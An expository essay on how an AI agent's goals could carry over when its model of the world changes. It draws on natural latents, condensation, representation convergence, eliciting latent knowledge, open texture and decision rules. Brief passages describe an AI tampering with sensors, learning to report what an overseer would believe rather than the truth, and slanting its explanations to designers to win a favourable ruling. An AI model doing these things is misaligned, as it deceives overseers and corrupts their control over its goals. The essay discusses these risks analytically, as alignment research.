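In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The batches nearly always have the same median, but a coin very close to fair could easily give heads in one and tails in the other. On average, someone who has seen one batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

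A rough calculation gives a figure close to 0.058. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction. The bias has about a 6% chance of being that close to one half, and in those cases the median is roughly a coin toss, or one bit.

Such errors can mislead because they are averages over what normally happens. If two versions of a target differ only in a state that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, knowing one version leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the other, which would pass any reasonable test. But if one version gives that state a very high score, an agent pursuing that version has a strong reason to make the state common. For instance, the contents of a vault are normally redundant between a camera and a scale, but not after someone puts lead on the scale and a screen in front of the camera.

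### What designers could have named in 1900

For the domain problem, the theorem is useful because designers can use it to identify which targets are safe to name before anyone knows the new ontology. They choose two parts of the world that their own theory predicts correctly and check that they could determine the target from either, without having to guess the latents of a future theory. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the same check to see whether their concepts are likely to carry over into later paradigms, as Newtonian gravity carried over into general relativity.

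"Diamond" meets the conditions for translation fairly well. Suppose a jeweller cuts a stone in two. She can tell from either half alone whether the stone was a diamond, by weighing it, shining light through it and scratching a sapphire with it. So any later theory that predicts the same test results, and fully explains why the halves behave alike, must contain something that determines whether the stone is a diamond. This holds whether the theory's basic terms are nuclei, quantum fields, or glint and murk. Being a diamond does not mediate between the halves, because they also share a colour and crystal orientation, but we have seen that it doesn't need to.

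The theorem still doesn't determine whether the designers meant "diamond" to include carbon-14. If a stone consisted entirely of carbon-14, each half would be about a sixth heavier than the same volume of ordinary diamond, so the jeweller could detect the carbon-14 from either half. Both "diamond, including carbon-14" and "diamond, excluding carbon-14" are therefore redundant, and the theorem guarantees that both can be translated. The designers would have given such stones a probability of zero, if they had thought of them at all, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ can take any value on outcomes with zero probability.

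"Welfare" meets the conditions less well. Let *X*₁ be what a woman says about her life and *X*₂ be how she behaves. She may say she is fine while she is miserable, and then nobody can infer her welfare from *X*₁. If we use her answers on two different days instead, the information they share is probably about her general temperament, not about how well either day went. There may also be too many candidates for welfare. Suppose that people who enjoy their lives are nearly always getting what they want. Then enjoyment and getting what one wants are both approximately redundant, and both will have counterparts in the new model, but people may have one without the other in lives unlike any the designers have observed. Severe pain seems a safer target than welfare as a whole, because it usually shows in a person's face, voice and pulse at once.

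### Assumptions that a new theory may break

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree only about *X*₁ and *X*₂, so it can apply even when their theories make different predictions about other things. This matters because people usually replace a theory after it has predicted something wrongly. Most chemists before the 1780s thought that water was an element, and they would not have expected an electric current to split it into two gases. Their successors did expect this, yet both groups were talking about water. In such a case, designers could choose observables to do with freezing and boiling and ignore electricity. But they would have to predict which parts of their theory will remain accurate, and they could be wrong.

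The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into *X*₁ and *X*₂. Similarly, de Blanc's method requires both models to use the same percepts, and a Ramsey sentence must keep some of the old vocabulary. All three methods need something to stay fixed while the rest of the ontology changes.

Another difficulty is that natural latents often don't exist. There is an exact one only if some constraint of the form *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) always holds, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given the value that the two sides share. Suppose that each of two neighbouring towns is equally likely to have rain or sun, and that their weather matches on 90% of days. A function of one town's weather can always equal a function of the other's only if both functions are constant. If Alice uses the first town's weather as her latent, its redundancy error is 0.47 bits, nearly half of that weather's 1 bit of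 entropy. If she uses a constant, its mediation error is 0.53 bits.

Grouping observables can make a variable a better approximate natural latent. A single roll of a die is weak evidence about its bias, but 500 rolls give a good estimate of it, so the bias is a good approximate natural latent between two batches of 500 rolls. Wentworth and Lorell say the interesting cases in practice are usually approximate.

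The theorem proves that a translation exists but does not supply it. Agents still have to do what Wentworth and Lorell call the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. The proof suggests a procedure in which designers could set Bob's latent to some value, let his model generate an *X*₁, and apply *f*₁ to it. This would be like running the jeweller's tests on a simulated half-stone. In the exact case, every *X*₁ that the model generates from that value gives the same answer, so one is enough. But the designers would first have to find the latents inside Bob's model and recognise the half-stone in its output. If Bob is one of AIXI's programs, there is no general way to do this, so Arbital's problem of unknown representation remains.

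### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a model of the world contains concepts of many different scopes. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat published *condensation*, a theory of when two agents will divide up a whole body of information in the same way. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it using the example of an information desk, where clerks keep information in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A guest asks one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, whatever the guest asks. The clerk can never fetch less than the information in the answers, and a *perfect condensation* achieves that minimum for every set of questions.

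Kirchner (2026) gives a small example in *Elementary condensation*. A coin flip chooses a topic, either animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Together the three words contain four bits of information. If each word has its own notebook, each notebook holds two bits, so a guest who asks about the first two words must read four bits, even though those words contain only three because they share a topic. If the topic is instead written in a notebook tagged with all three words, and one further bit is kept for each word, the guest reads the minimum number of bits for every set of questions. If the topic is tagged with only the second and third words, a guest who asks about the first two must again read four bits.

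Eisenstat proved that if Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same questions, then for any set of tags, Alice's notebooks with at least those tags together determine the contents of Bob's notebooks with at least those tags, and vice versa. In the lamp example, Alice files *B* under both photographs and *N*₁ under the first. Bob might file *B* in the same place but write, under the first photograph, only whether the dust matches the lamp. Alice can't recover *N*₁ from Bob's notebook for the first photograph alone, but she can if she also reads the one containing *B*.

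Condensation keeps the dust, which a natural latent leaves out, because Bob must be able to reconstruct the photographs and not merely explain what they have in common. Gillen and Chiang (2026) show in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* that agreement between two natural latents is a special case of agreement between two condensations.

Perfect condensation is demanding because one must be able to work out the contents of any shared notebook from a single answer to which it contributes. Demski points out that this is not always possible, even approximately. Suppose the first two answers are independent coin flips and the third is whether they match. Any two of the answers are independent, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. Three separate notebooks hold three bits, although two bits are enough to answer all three questions. If the clerks instead put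 two bits in one notebook tagged with all three questions, a guest with only one question has to read two bits instead of one.

Eisenstat's follow-up, *Research directions in condensation* (2026), uses a looser property, *almost perfect condensation*, in which recovering a latent may take a fairly large group of observations. He expects two agents' latents to match one-to-one if the latents also contribute to clearly different sets of observations. Without that condition, a small set of one agent's latents still determines each latent of the other. His example is a collection of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice and each die contributes to many observations.

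Eisenstat calls this example somewhat artificial and would like better ones. He explains why an ordinary visual scene is difficult. A tree and one of its branches ought to be separate latents, so one should be able to work out the tree's shape without looking at the branch. But the branch is a large enough part of the tree that someone who hasn't seen the branch may not know the tree's shape well. Two agents may divide a random walk, a path made of random steps, into intervals at different points, so that each latent of one agent corresponds to a few latents of the other. A goal attached to a single latent could still have a value after a switch from one agent's latents to the other's, but designers would need to know which few latents to combine.

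Kirchner tested the theory's scoring method on features extracted from language models, including GPT-2 small. He compared a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activity using many features of which only a few are active at once, with principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation. On artificial data with known concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score, and it also did better on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis did better on a task in which the shared concept was which of 50 words came first. Kirchner says he did not test whether two representations with good scores agree, which designers would most like to know.

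### Do trained models share concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell think different minds largely converge on the same concepts in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already singled out most of the things that words refer to. Researchers also find human-recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and engineers can merge parts of different networks.

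They also cite the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as neural networks become more capable, they represent things in increasingly similar ways, even if one handles images and another text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

To test it, researchers might give one model pictures and another model their captions. Each model turns each item into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. A local measure checks whether an item has the same nearest neighbours in both spaces. A global measure, such as *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items.

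Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that such scores can rise with the size of the models even if the models are unrelated. With *n* items and *d* numbers per item, the CKA of two unrelated models is roughly proportional to *d*/*n*, so wider models look more alike. The chance level for the overlap between sets of *k* neighbours is *k*/(*n* − 1) whatever the width, or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models then have more chances to match by luck, with 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

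Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that a picture of a cat might be paired with a caption about a bus. They repeated the comparison many times on shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffling usually produced. Most of the global convergence disappeared after this correction. An item's neighbours in image models still overlapped significantly with its neighbours in text models, but the distances between neighbours did not match.

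This result is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the global trend, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

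By contrast, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters had an average CKA of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Some of the similarity between trained models must come from their shared architecture rather than from anything they have learned about the world. The models converged mainly where they process their inputs, and most strongly on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Model width can inflate CKA, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but they don't suggest that learning always brings models closer together.

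Even a high score wouldn't show that a translation works on new cases, which is what designers need. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that no one can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its defenders specify which differences between models count as mere differences of format. If they allow any linear map, convergence on a finite sample can be nearly trivial. For example, if a model represents 1,000 items with 4,000 numbers each, a linear map can generally send its points exactly onto those of any other model, even if the two are unrelated. Two models may also agree on one range of inputs and differ elsewhere, so a translator for "diamond" that works perfectly on gemstones in shops might fail on anything unusual.

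*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that without an account of what fixes a representation's content, the hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for representation. Similarly, identical networks trained on Earth and Twin Earth would get a perfect similarity score on any measure, but if Putnam is right, they would represent different liquids.

Most of this research concerns models of images and text. An agent with a goal also needs a model of what its actions will do, and according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly begun to study convergence in such models. None of these experiments could settle what happens with an unforeseen ontology either, because the models learned from pictures and sentences that people had produced and so very likely picked up many of the same concepts. An agent that has worked out a new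 physics from its own experiments may be quite different.

### Translation by default

Some alignment researchers think correct translation may come by default. Developers would train a system to answer questions in human terms about cases they can check, and the system would learn to translate from its own model because that is a good way to get the answers right. On this view, the worry about ontologies may resemble the worry about "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no learning method is better than any other on average over all possible problems. Those theorems are correct, but machine learning still works because our world is much more regular than most possible ones.

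The reply is that people can ignore the no-free-lunch theorems because they have seen learning succeed in a huge number of cases. They have no comparable record of successful translation out of an ontology that humans don't share. This seems right. Translation could well happen by default, but the similarity scores are not a good reason to rely on it.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training an AI system to report what it knows can fail even in favourable conditions. In one of their examples, developers use a human engineer's judgments to train a system to say whether pieces of code are correct. Even if all of those judgments are right, the system could learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies score perfectly in training and differ only on code with bugs too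 subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method doesn't favour either of two equally capable systems, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer. But if the engineer makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every system that does as well as possible in training predicts the engineer.

In the vault example, the theorem implies that a system might learn to report diamonds whenever a person watching the camera would believe they are there. It does not establish how likely this is. Real training methods favour some systems over others. If they favour simple ones, they might produce the honest policy, since it might be simpler than a detailed model of a fallible engineer. The theorem therefore does not rule out translation by default, but it shows that correct answers in training are not enough to guarantee it.

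The theorem also deals with an easier problem than the one facing the designers of 1900, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers use the same variables with the same names. They leave the harder case to future work, and wonder what an honest answer would be if nothing in the system's model corresponded to what it was asked about.

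## When no method gives a value

A designer may be unable to say whether a certain stone in an unfamiliar universe is diamond, even if she has a complete description of that universe, a reliable translation of it into her own terms and all the time she needs to think. This can happen because nothing she ever meant by "diamond" determines the answer. The same problem has arisen with both ordinary and scientific words, and philosophers disagree about what those words meant before such cases arose.

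### Cats that return from the dead

In 1945 Waismann imagined someone who says there is a cat next door, goes in, strokes it and makes it purr. He asked what she should say if the creature later grew gigantic or could be revived after death. She might call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Waismann held that most of our empirical concepts allow for such cases, and called this feature *open texture*. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says a predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the predicate's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether it applies.

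Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which we can remedy with more accurate rules. If "tall" is too vague for some purpose, we can agree that it applies to men of at least 1.835 metres. We can't do the same for "cat", because we don't know in advance where gaps in its definition will appear. Simon Blackburn gives the example of "mother", which was not vague. But medical technology can now divide the role among the woman who produces the egg, the woman who carries the foetus and the woman who brings up the child. Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which is the real mother.

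On Waismann's account, "cat" had no value for the creature next door. His other main example is less convincing. Suppose someone finds a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new sort of radiation. Many philosophers would say that "gold" already has a value here and we just haven't worked it out. On their view, the word refers to a *natural kind*, a division that exists in nature whether or not anyone has noticed it, and physicists can check whether the substance belongs to it by counting the protons in its nuclei. Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The gold example seems open to this objection, since we can be unsure whether something is gold even when there is a fact about it.

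Shapiro and Roberts take no side on natural kinds, but they point out that appealing to them works only in worlds enough like ours to have the same natural divisions. An unforeseen ontology may well have different ones. They add that how we classify things depends on our purpose. For example, a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges.

Some gaps appear because people took something for granted. In a 1951 paper, Waismann imagined a world where the number of hourglass turns in a day keeps changing, and no other way of measuring time agrees with either the day or the hourglass. Suppose an agent in that world has to finish a job in as little time as possible. One plan might take the fewest days and another the fewest hourglass turns. "Time" would have several candidate values, and the designers would never have had a reason to choose between them.

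### The druids and the aeroplane

Mark Wilson's 1982 article *Predicate Meets Property* describes another case. An isolated community of druids speaks a language much like English but has never seen an aeroplane. If they first see one in the air, they call it a bird, and they call later aeroplanes birds too. If they first find one on the ground in the forest, with its crew living inside, they call it a house and would deny that it is a bird. Either way, they think they are using the word "bird" as they always have.

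It seems better to say that the old word "bird" had no value for aeroplanes. If it had one that nobody had worked out, one of these two communities would be making a mistake, but they have the same past and the same aeroplane, and it is hard to find anything in either that would show which one. One could also say that the word had two equally good values, flying things and feathered animals, which had always covered the same things in the druids' experience (if we ignore bats and insects). Both descriptions imply that the druids' earlier use of the word did not require either answer, so they differ less than they appear to.

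The order of events can affect which goal an agent pursues, which is worrying for a designer. Two agents could start with the same program and end up knowing the same facts about carbon, yet pursue different goals because one learned about isotopes while studying chemical bonds and the other while studying radioactivity. Such cases may not be rare. De Benedetto groups Wilson's "conceptual wanderings" with Waismann's open texture as models in which the outcome of conceptual change is indeterminate.

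### Two candidates for Newton's "mass"

Hartry Field's 1973 article *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* is about Newton's word "mass", whose candidate referents we can state exactly. Newton believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same for every observer. According to relativity, no single quantity fits both beliefs. *Relativistic mass* gives the right momentum but increases with speed, while *proper mass* is the same for every observer but gives the wrong momentum. At 60% of the speed of light, a body with a proper mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the two differ by only about five parts in a billion, so Newton had no occasion to choose between them.

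Field concludes that Newton's word *partially denoted* both quantities. A sentence of Newton's is true if it is true whichever quantity we assign to "mass", false if it is false on both assignments, and otherwise neither. For example, Field counts it as true that accelerating a body uniformly from one given velocity to another takes more force if its mass is greater. "Momentum is mass times velocity" and "mass is the same for every observer" are each neither true nor false. Joining them with "and" gives a false sentence, because no assignment makes both parts true.

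"Mass" had several equally good values, and a goal stated in terms of it may or may not be indeterminate as a result. Suppose an agent has to keep the mass of a package below 1.1 kg, and the package has a proper mass of 1 kg and is travelling at 60% of the speed of light. The package satisfies the goal if "mass" refers to proper mass, but violates it if "mass" refers to relativistic mass, which is 1.25 kg. But if the agent only has to choose the package with the least mass, and all the packages travel at that speed, each one's relativistic mass is 1.25 times its proper mass, so the same package has the least mass in either sense.

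### Indeterminate as a third answer

Chalmers allows a sentence to be indeterminate in a scenario, so a function can assign every scenario a truth-value, counting "indeterminate" as one, and still give an agent no guidance in some scenarios. A designer who is told that her goal "has a value in every scenario" should ask whether those values include "indeterminate".

Chalmers also deals with sentences that reasoning alone can show to be indeterminate. He counts a sentence as epistemically possible only if reasoning cannot show that it is false or indeterminate. A simpler definition would count a sentence as possible unless we can establish its negation. But if a sentence is indeterminate, so is its negation, and nobody can know either, so this definition would count the sentence as possible although no scenario makes it true. An ideal agent with a complete description could likewise work out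 that a verdict was missing, and then report the gap or handle it by a special rule instead of searching for an answer that doesn't exist.

The label "indeterminate" loses some information, however. Chalmers generally assumes that the truth-value of a compound sentence depends only on the truth-values of its parts. If so, joining two indeterminate sentences with "and" must always give the same result. That result should be "indeterminate", since joining a sentence to itself shouldn't make it false. Field's method gives "false" for the two beliefs about mass joined by "and" because it keeps track of the candidates. A designer who wants to use what the candidates have in common has to keep a list of them.

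### Discovering a value or deciding on one

If the designers eventually rule that carbon-14 counts as diamond, they might be discovering a value that their goal function already had, or they might be replacing the function with a new one.

We can try to tell which by using the test in Chalmers's *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, which compares a person's later judgment with what they would have said beforehand. In one example, Fred says that all bachelors are untidy. When someone shows him a tidy unmarried man of 25, he answers that the man isn't a bachelor because bachelors must be over 30. Unless Fred would have said the same beforehand, he has either changed the meaning of "bachelor" or been irrational.

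By this test, a designer who rules on a real gap has changed her concept, because its value in that scenario was "indeterminate" and now isn't. But her change is much milder than Fred's, because he discarded a verdict he already had. Her new function agrees with the old one wherever the old one gave a verdict, so mathematicians would call it an *extension*. An extension is faithful to the original goal in the sense that it breaks no earlier commitment, but the opposite ruling would have been just as faithful.

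We can also try the test on the druids. Before any aeroplane arrives, we give them a complete description of it, including both its flight and its time on the ground. There are three possibilities:

- After enough reflection, they would all give the same answer, so one of Wilson's two communities later makes a mistake.
- They would find that nothing settles the matter, so each community later extends the word in its own way.
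- They would give a high probability to "that is a bird" on the supposition that they first see the aeroplane flying, and a low one on the supposition that they first find it on the ground. Both communities then do exactly what they would have predicted, and neither changes the meaning.

The third possibility fits the idea that a context includes the agent's history. But it is an odd thing to believe about birds. A druid who noticed it would have to say that the parked aeroplane is a bird because of the day she first saw it.

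In *Embodied Knowledge, Conceptual Change, and the A Priori*, Rupert (2016) argues that bodily interaction with the world, and the subconscious processing that goes with it, can change how people are disposed to apply their concepts in ways they could not have worked out in advance, even from a complete description. If he is right, watching an aeroplane fly may affect a druid in a way that reading about it would not. Her later use of "bird" would then be neither a discovery of what she already meant nor a decision she was aware of making. Chalmers's handout *Revisability and Conceptual Change* lists a related objection, that people might rationally reset their starting probabilities. A ruling could then fail the test without any change of meaning.

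Communities often just decide. Shapiro and Roberts remark that one of Waismann's stock examples of a definition, "A planet is a heavenly body revolving round the sun", was not the best choice, given what has happened to Pluto. Astronomers settled Pluto's status by a vote in 2006, which suggests that they were making a decision rather than discovering a fact. Shapiro and Roberts note that a word can instead acquire two senses, or people can introduce new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". New terms help people to talk, but they help an agent less. If we replace "diamond" with "carbon-12 diamond" and "carbon-14 diamond", the agent still needs to know how much each is worth.

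Chalmers, in *Conceptual Analysis and Ordinary Language Philosophy*, suggests that we ask what role we want *X* to play, and then see what can play it, instead of asking what *X* is. If the designers want diamonds for drill bits, the extra neutrons in carbon-14 hardly matter. If they want a gem that will last for a million years, carbon-14 is useless, because half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The designers can say what role they want even if there is no fact about what they meant by "diamond". Chalmers warns that roles have to be stated in words too, so the same sort of dispute can arise again, and we may have to repeat the process.

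He also suspects that most philosophical terms have no single privileged role, and that different things play different roles best. This would be a problem for goals about justice or welfare, because designers who care about several roles at once would have to say how much each matters, and they may never have thought about it.

### Choosing between plans when an outcome has no value

Suppose that an agent measures utility in tonnes of diamond. Plan A yields 10 tonnes with a probability of 0.9, and with a probability of 0.1 it leads to an outcome *u* that the goal function doesn't value. Plan B yields 8 tonnes for certain. The expected utility of plan A is

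0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × *u* = 9 + 0.1*u*

which is more than 8 exactly when *u* is greater than −10. The agent therefore doesn't need a value for *u*, as long as it knows that *u* is above −10. If the outcome can only contain some amount of diamond or none, *u* can't be negative, and the agent should choose plan A.

If the probability of the unvalued outcome is *p*, plan A is better when *u* is greater than 10 − 2/*p*:

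| Probability of the unvalued outcome | Plan A is better if *u* is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | −190 |
| 5% | −30 |
| 10% | −10 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 6 |

A gap therefore does little harm if the unfamiliar outcome is unlikely and its value has a floor. With a floor of zero, the agent can choose plan A whenever the probability of that outcome is 20% or less. But the floor depends on the goal. A goal that also covers people's welfare has a much lower floor, because the unfamiliar outcome might include terrible suffering. If *u* could be as low as minus a million, the agent could be sure that plan A was better only if the probability was below about two in a million.

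An agent can sometimes compare two plans even when both could lead to an outcome that has no defined value. If two plans have the same 10% chance of leading to the same unvalued outcome, and otherwise yield 10 tonnes and 8 tonnes, the first is better by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 tonnes on average, whatever the outcome is worth. An agent that gave up as soon as it found an undefined term in a sum would fail to rank them.

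When no bound settles the choice, it matters why the value is missing. Suppose *u* is either 5 or −30. Plan A is then worth either 9.5 or 6, and plan B is still worth 8.

If there is a fact about which value is right and the agent thinks the two are equally likely, plan A is worth 7.75 on average, so the agent should choose plan B. It would do better to investigate first. It could then choose plan A if the value turned out to be 5 and plan B if it turned out to be −30, for an average of 8.75. Investigating is therefore worth up to 0.75 tonnes. But if 5 and −30 are equally good values, as with Newton's "mass", there is nothing to investigate, and any tonnes the agent spends researching what the goal really meant are wasted.

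### A price for "none of the above"

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017) that people can put a utility on outcomes they cannot imagine. In their theory, a decision-maker has a list of the outcomes she knows about, plus an entry for "none of the above". This entry has its own probability and utility, and both are reflected in her choices. Someone who dreads the unknown will give up a lot to avoid a plan that might lead to it, while someone who finds it exciting may seek it out.

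Their theory also requires that a discovery leave the relative probabilities of the outcomes she already knew about unchanged, an approach they call *reverse Bayesianism*. Suppose she gives a drug a 60% chance of curing a patient, a 30% chance of having no effect and a 10% chance of doing something she can't describe. She then learns of a side effect and gives it 4 of those last 10 percentage points. The cure is still twice as likely as no effect, and 6% remains for whatever else she hasn't thought of.

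A catch-all utility helps greatly with the domain problem because the designers of 1900 could have written the description "none of the above", which gives the agent an input for any context that has no other description. But the same number has to cover universes full of diamonds and universes without any, so choosing it means choosing how the agent treats surprises in general, and a bad choice can make the agent behave strangely. In the example of the two plans, an agent whose catch-all utility was 12 would prefer almost anything it couldn't describe to a guaranteed 10 tonnes. An agent whose catch-all utility was −1,000 would turn down plan A if the chance of a surprise was more than about 0.2%, and would probably explore very little.

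The catch-all also stops applying once the agent understands what it has found. A physicist can describe a carbon-14 stone completely, so it doesn't count as indescribable. Designers could extend the catch-all to cases that can be described but to which no method gives a value. They would then be assuming that all such cases are about equally good, which seems even less plausible than assuming this of outcomes nobody can imagine.

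### Acting where the candidates agree

Another approach is to consider every admissible extension of the agent's goal function, that is, every reasonable way to fill in the missing values. The agent takes an option if it is best under all of them, just as Field counts a sentence as true if it is true on every assignment.

Suppose one mine contains 100 kg of ordinary diamond, and a second contains 60 kg of ordinary diamond and 30 kg of carbon-14 diamond. The first mine has more diamond whether carbon-14 diamond counts (100 kg to 90 kg) or not (100 kg to 60 kg), so the agent can start digging there without settling that question. If the second mine has 50 kg of carbon-14 diamond instead, it has more diamond than the first on the extension that counts carbon-14 diamond (110 kg to 100 kg) but less on the one that doesn't (60 kg to 100 kg), so the rule gives no answer.

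An agent that treats such pairs of options as equally acceptable can end up worse off through a series of swaps. Suppose it owns a mine with 61 kg of ordinary diamond and 50 kg of carbon-14 diamond. It may swap this for the mine with 100 kg of ordinary diamond, since each mine is better on one of the extensions. For the same reason, it may then swap that for the mine with 60 kg of ordinary diamond and 50 kg of carbon-14 diamond, which is 1 kg worse than its original mine on both extensions. The agent can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and never accepting an option that is worse than one of those on every extension. Alternatively, it could give each extension a weight and take an average. With equal weights, the last mine is worth 85 kg, so the mine with 100 kg is better. But the agent would need some way to choose the weights, and they can't represent probabilities of being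 right if no extension is the right one.

It is harder to decide which extensions to admit. If the list includes a function that switches from diamond to granite in unfamiliar universes, as Kripke's sceptic might propose, the extensions will rarely agree about anything important. If the list is too short, they will agree too easily. Deciding that the narrow and broad readings of "diamond" are the only serious candidates required the concept of isotopes. In an unforeseen ontology, someone has to formulate the candidates in the new vocabulary, and the agent has to assume that the list includes every reading the designers would have taken seriously.

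### Generalising from the cases already settled

De Blanc ends his paper by suggesting a way to remove the distinction between an agent's uncertainty about which model is right and its uncertainty about which state the world is in. Designers could specify a single large model, give utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. He does not say how the agent should generalise, but he recommends finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their understanding of the world changes.

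Stuart Armstrong has worked on this problem under the names *model splintering* and *concept extrapolation*. A model splinters, in his sense, when features that always occurred together no longer do. If every diamond the designers had seen came out of the ground, "carbon lattice" and "carbon lattice that formed underground" would fit their examples equally well, but only the first would fit a stone grown in a laboratory. Armstrong wants an agent to notice when this has happened, work out the different ways its goal could extend to the new situation, and then choose cautiously among them or ask for help.

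A well-known experiment shows what happens without such a method. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards in training, and the agent had learned something closer to going right. In 2023, Aligned AI, a company Armstrong co-founded, announced that it had used concept extrapolation to make an agent go for the coin more often.

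*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, describes a related method that trains several classifiers at once to agree on the labelled examples and disagree as much as possible on unlabelled examples from the new setting. A few extra labels are then enough to choose between them. A designer could use something similar to generate the list of admissible extensions, which she would otherwise have to imagine herself.

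These results are encouraging for cases like the coin, where both candidate features were visible on the screen from the start. The disagreement method also needs examples from the new setting, though they can be unlabelled. Designers who switch an agent on before anyone has discovered nuclei have no such examples, so the agent would have to extrapolate after building its new model. At most, any such method can list the ways a goal might continue and pick the simplest or most natural one. If two continuations are equally natural and both fit the labels, the choice between them has to come from another source.

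### Rescuing the utility function

Someone who learns that everything consists of atoms may conclude that love and people aren't real and that nothing matters. Arbital compares this person to an agent that cares only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms. Both have lost track of what they valued because it isn't among the basic objects in their new picture of the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, proposes an alternative he calls *rescuing the utility function*. When a goal refers to something that turns out not to be fundamental, or not quite as people had imagined it, the agent should find whatever plays the same role in the new theory and care about that. People who wanted a warm house still wanted one after physicists replaced the theory of a heat fluid with the theory of moving molecules.

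This is good advice, and people usually follow it without noticing. But it assumes that exactly one thing in the unforeseen context fills the old role well enough. Nothing does for witches, so the sensible response is to drop the goal, not to look for the nearest thing to a witch. Someone therefore has to specify how good a match must be before a rescue makes sense. The assumption also fails for "mass", because relativistic mass and proper mass each fill part of the role that Newton gave to one quantity. Nobody has yet turned the advice into a procedure, either. Arbital says that there is no formula, or even a candidate formula, for *utility rebinding*, its name for the step from the old carbon atoms to six-proton nuclei.

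Arbital suggests that designers may need to separate two parts of the problem. The first is the formal question of how to redefine carbon as a kind of nucleus if carbon-12 were the only isotope. The second is how to identify borderline cases and get an answer about them. Solving the first would give the agent a goal that worked for nearly every diamond in the ground.

The second part depends on what people value, as in Arbital's example of the chimpanzee. We are used to caring about whole human minds. Once we learn that minds have parts, we can see that chimpanzees have some of them, such as empathy and the ability to plan, but have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Even if we knew everything about their brains, we would still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. A programmer who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions makes that decision, perhaps while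 thinking she is only updating terminology.

### Asking the designers

The obvious way to settle a borderline case is to ask the goal's designers. They can instruct the agent from the start to follow their ruling in any case the goal doesn't cover. Although the designers decide each ruling, the agent can treat it as a discovery about its original goal function, because that function already took rulings as input. The function then has a value in every context where the designers make a ruling, even if they didn't foresee that context.

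Asking the designers requires the agent to identify them. According to Arbital, the agent's definition of a designer may fail in the same way as its definition of diamond. If the goal describes designers as beings made of carbon atoms, and the agent's new model contains only quantum fields, the agent may not know whom to ask. One could instead define the designers as whoever types at a certain keyboard, which would still work under any new physics that left the keyboard's signals in place. But the goal is then about percepts, and anyone who reaches the keyboard counts as a designer, including the agent itself.

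The designers must also understand the question. Designers in 1900 would have needed years of physics before they could say anything useful about quantum fields, and the agent might be their only teacher. If the question has no settled answer, the agent's explanation may determine what they say, much as the druids' first sight of an aeroplane determined what they called it. An agent that scores better under one ruling than another also has a reason to choose explanations that favour that ruling. The designers could ask for several explanations with different emphases and see whether their answer changes. If it does, they are probably choosing an answer, and can at least do so deliberately.

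Asking also takes time, and some choices must be made before an answer arrives. Meanwhile, the agent can use a bound on the missing value or act where the admissible extensions agree, and it can avoid steps that would be hard to undo under any of them. For example, if it finds a seam of carbon-14 diamond and doesn't know whether the stones count, it can leave them in the ground and dig somewhere else.
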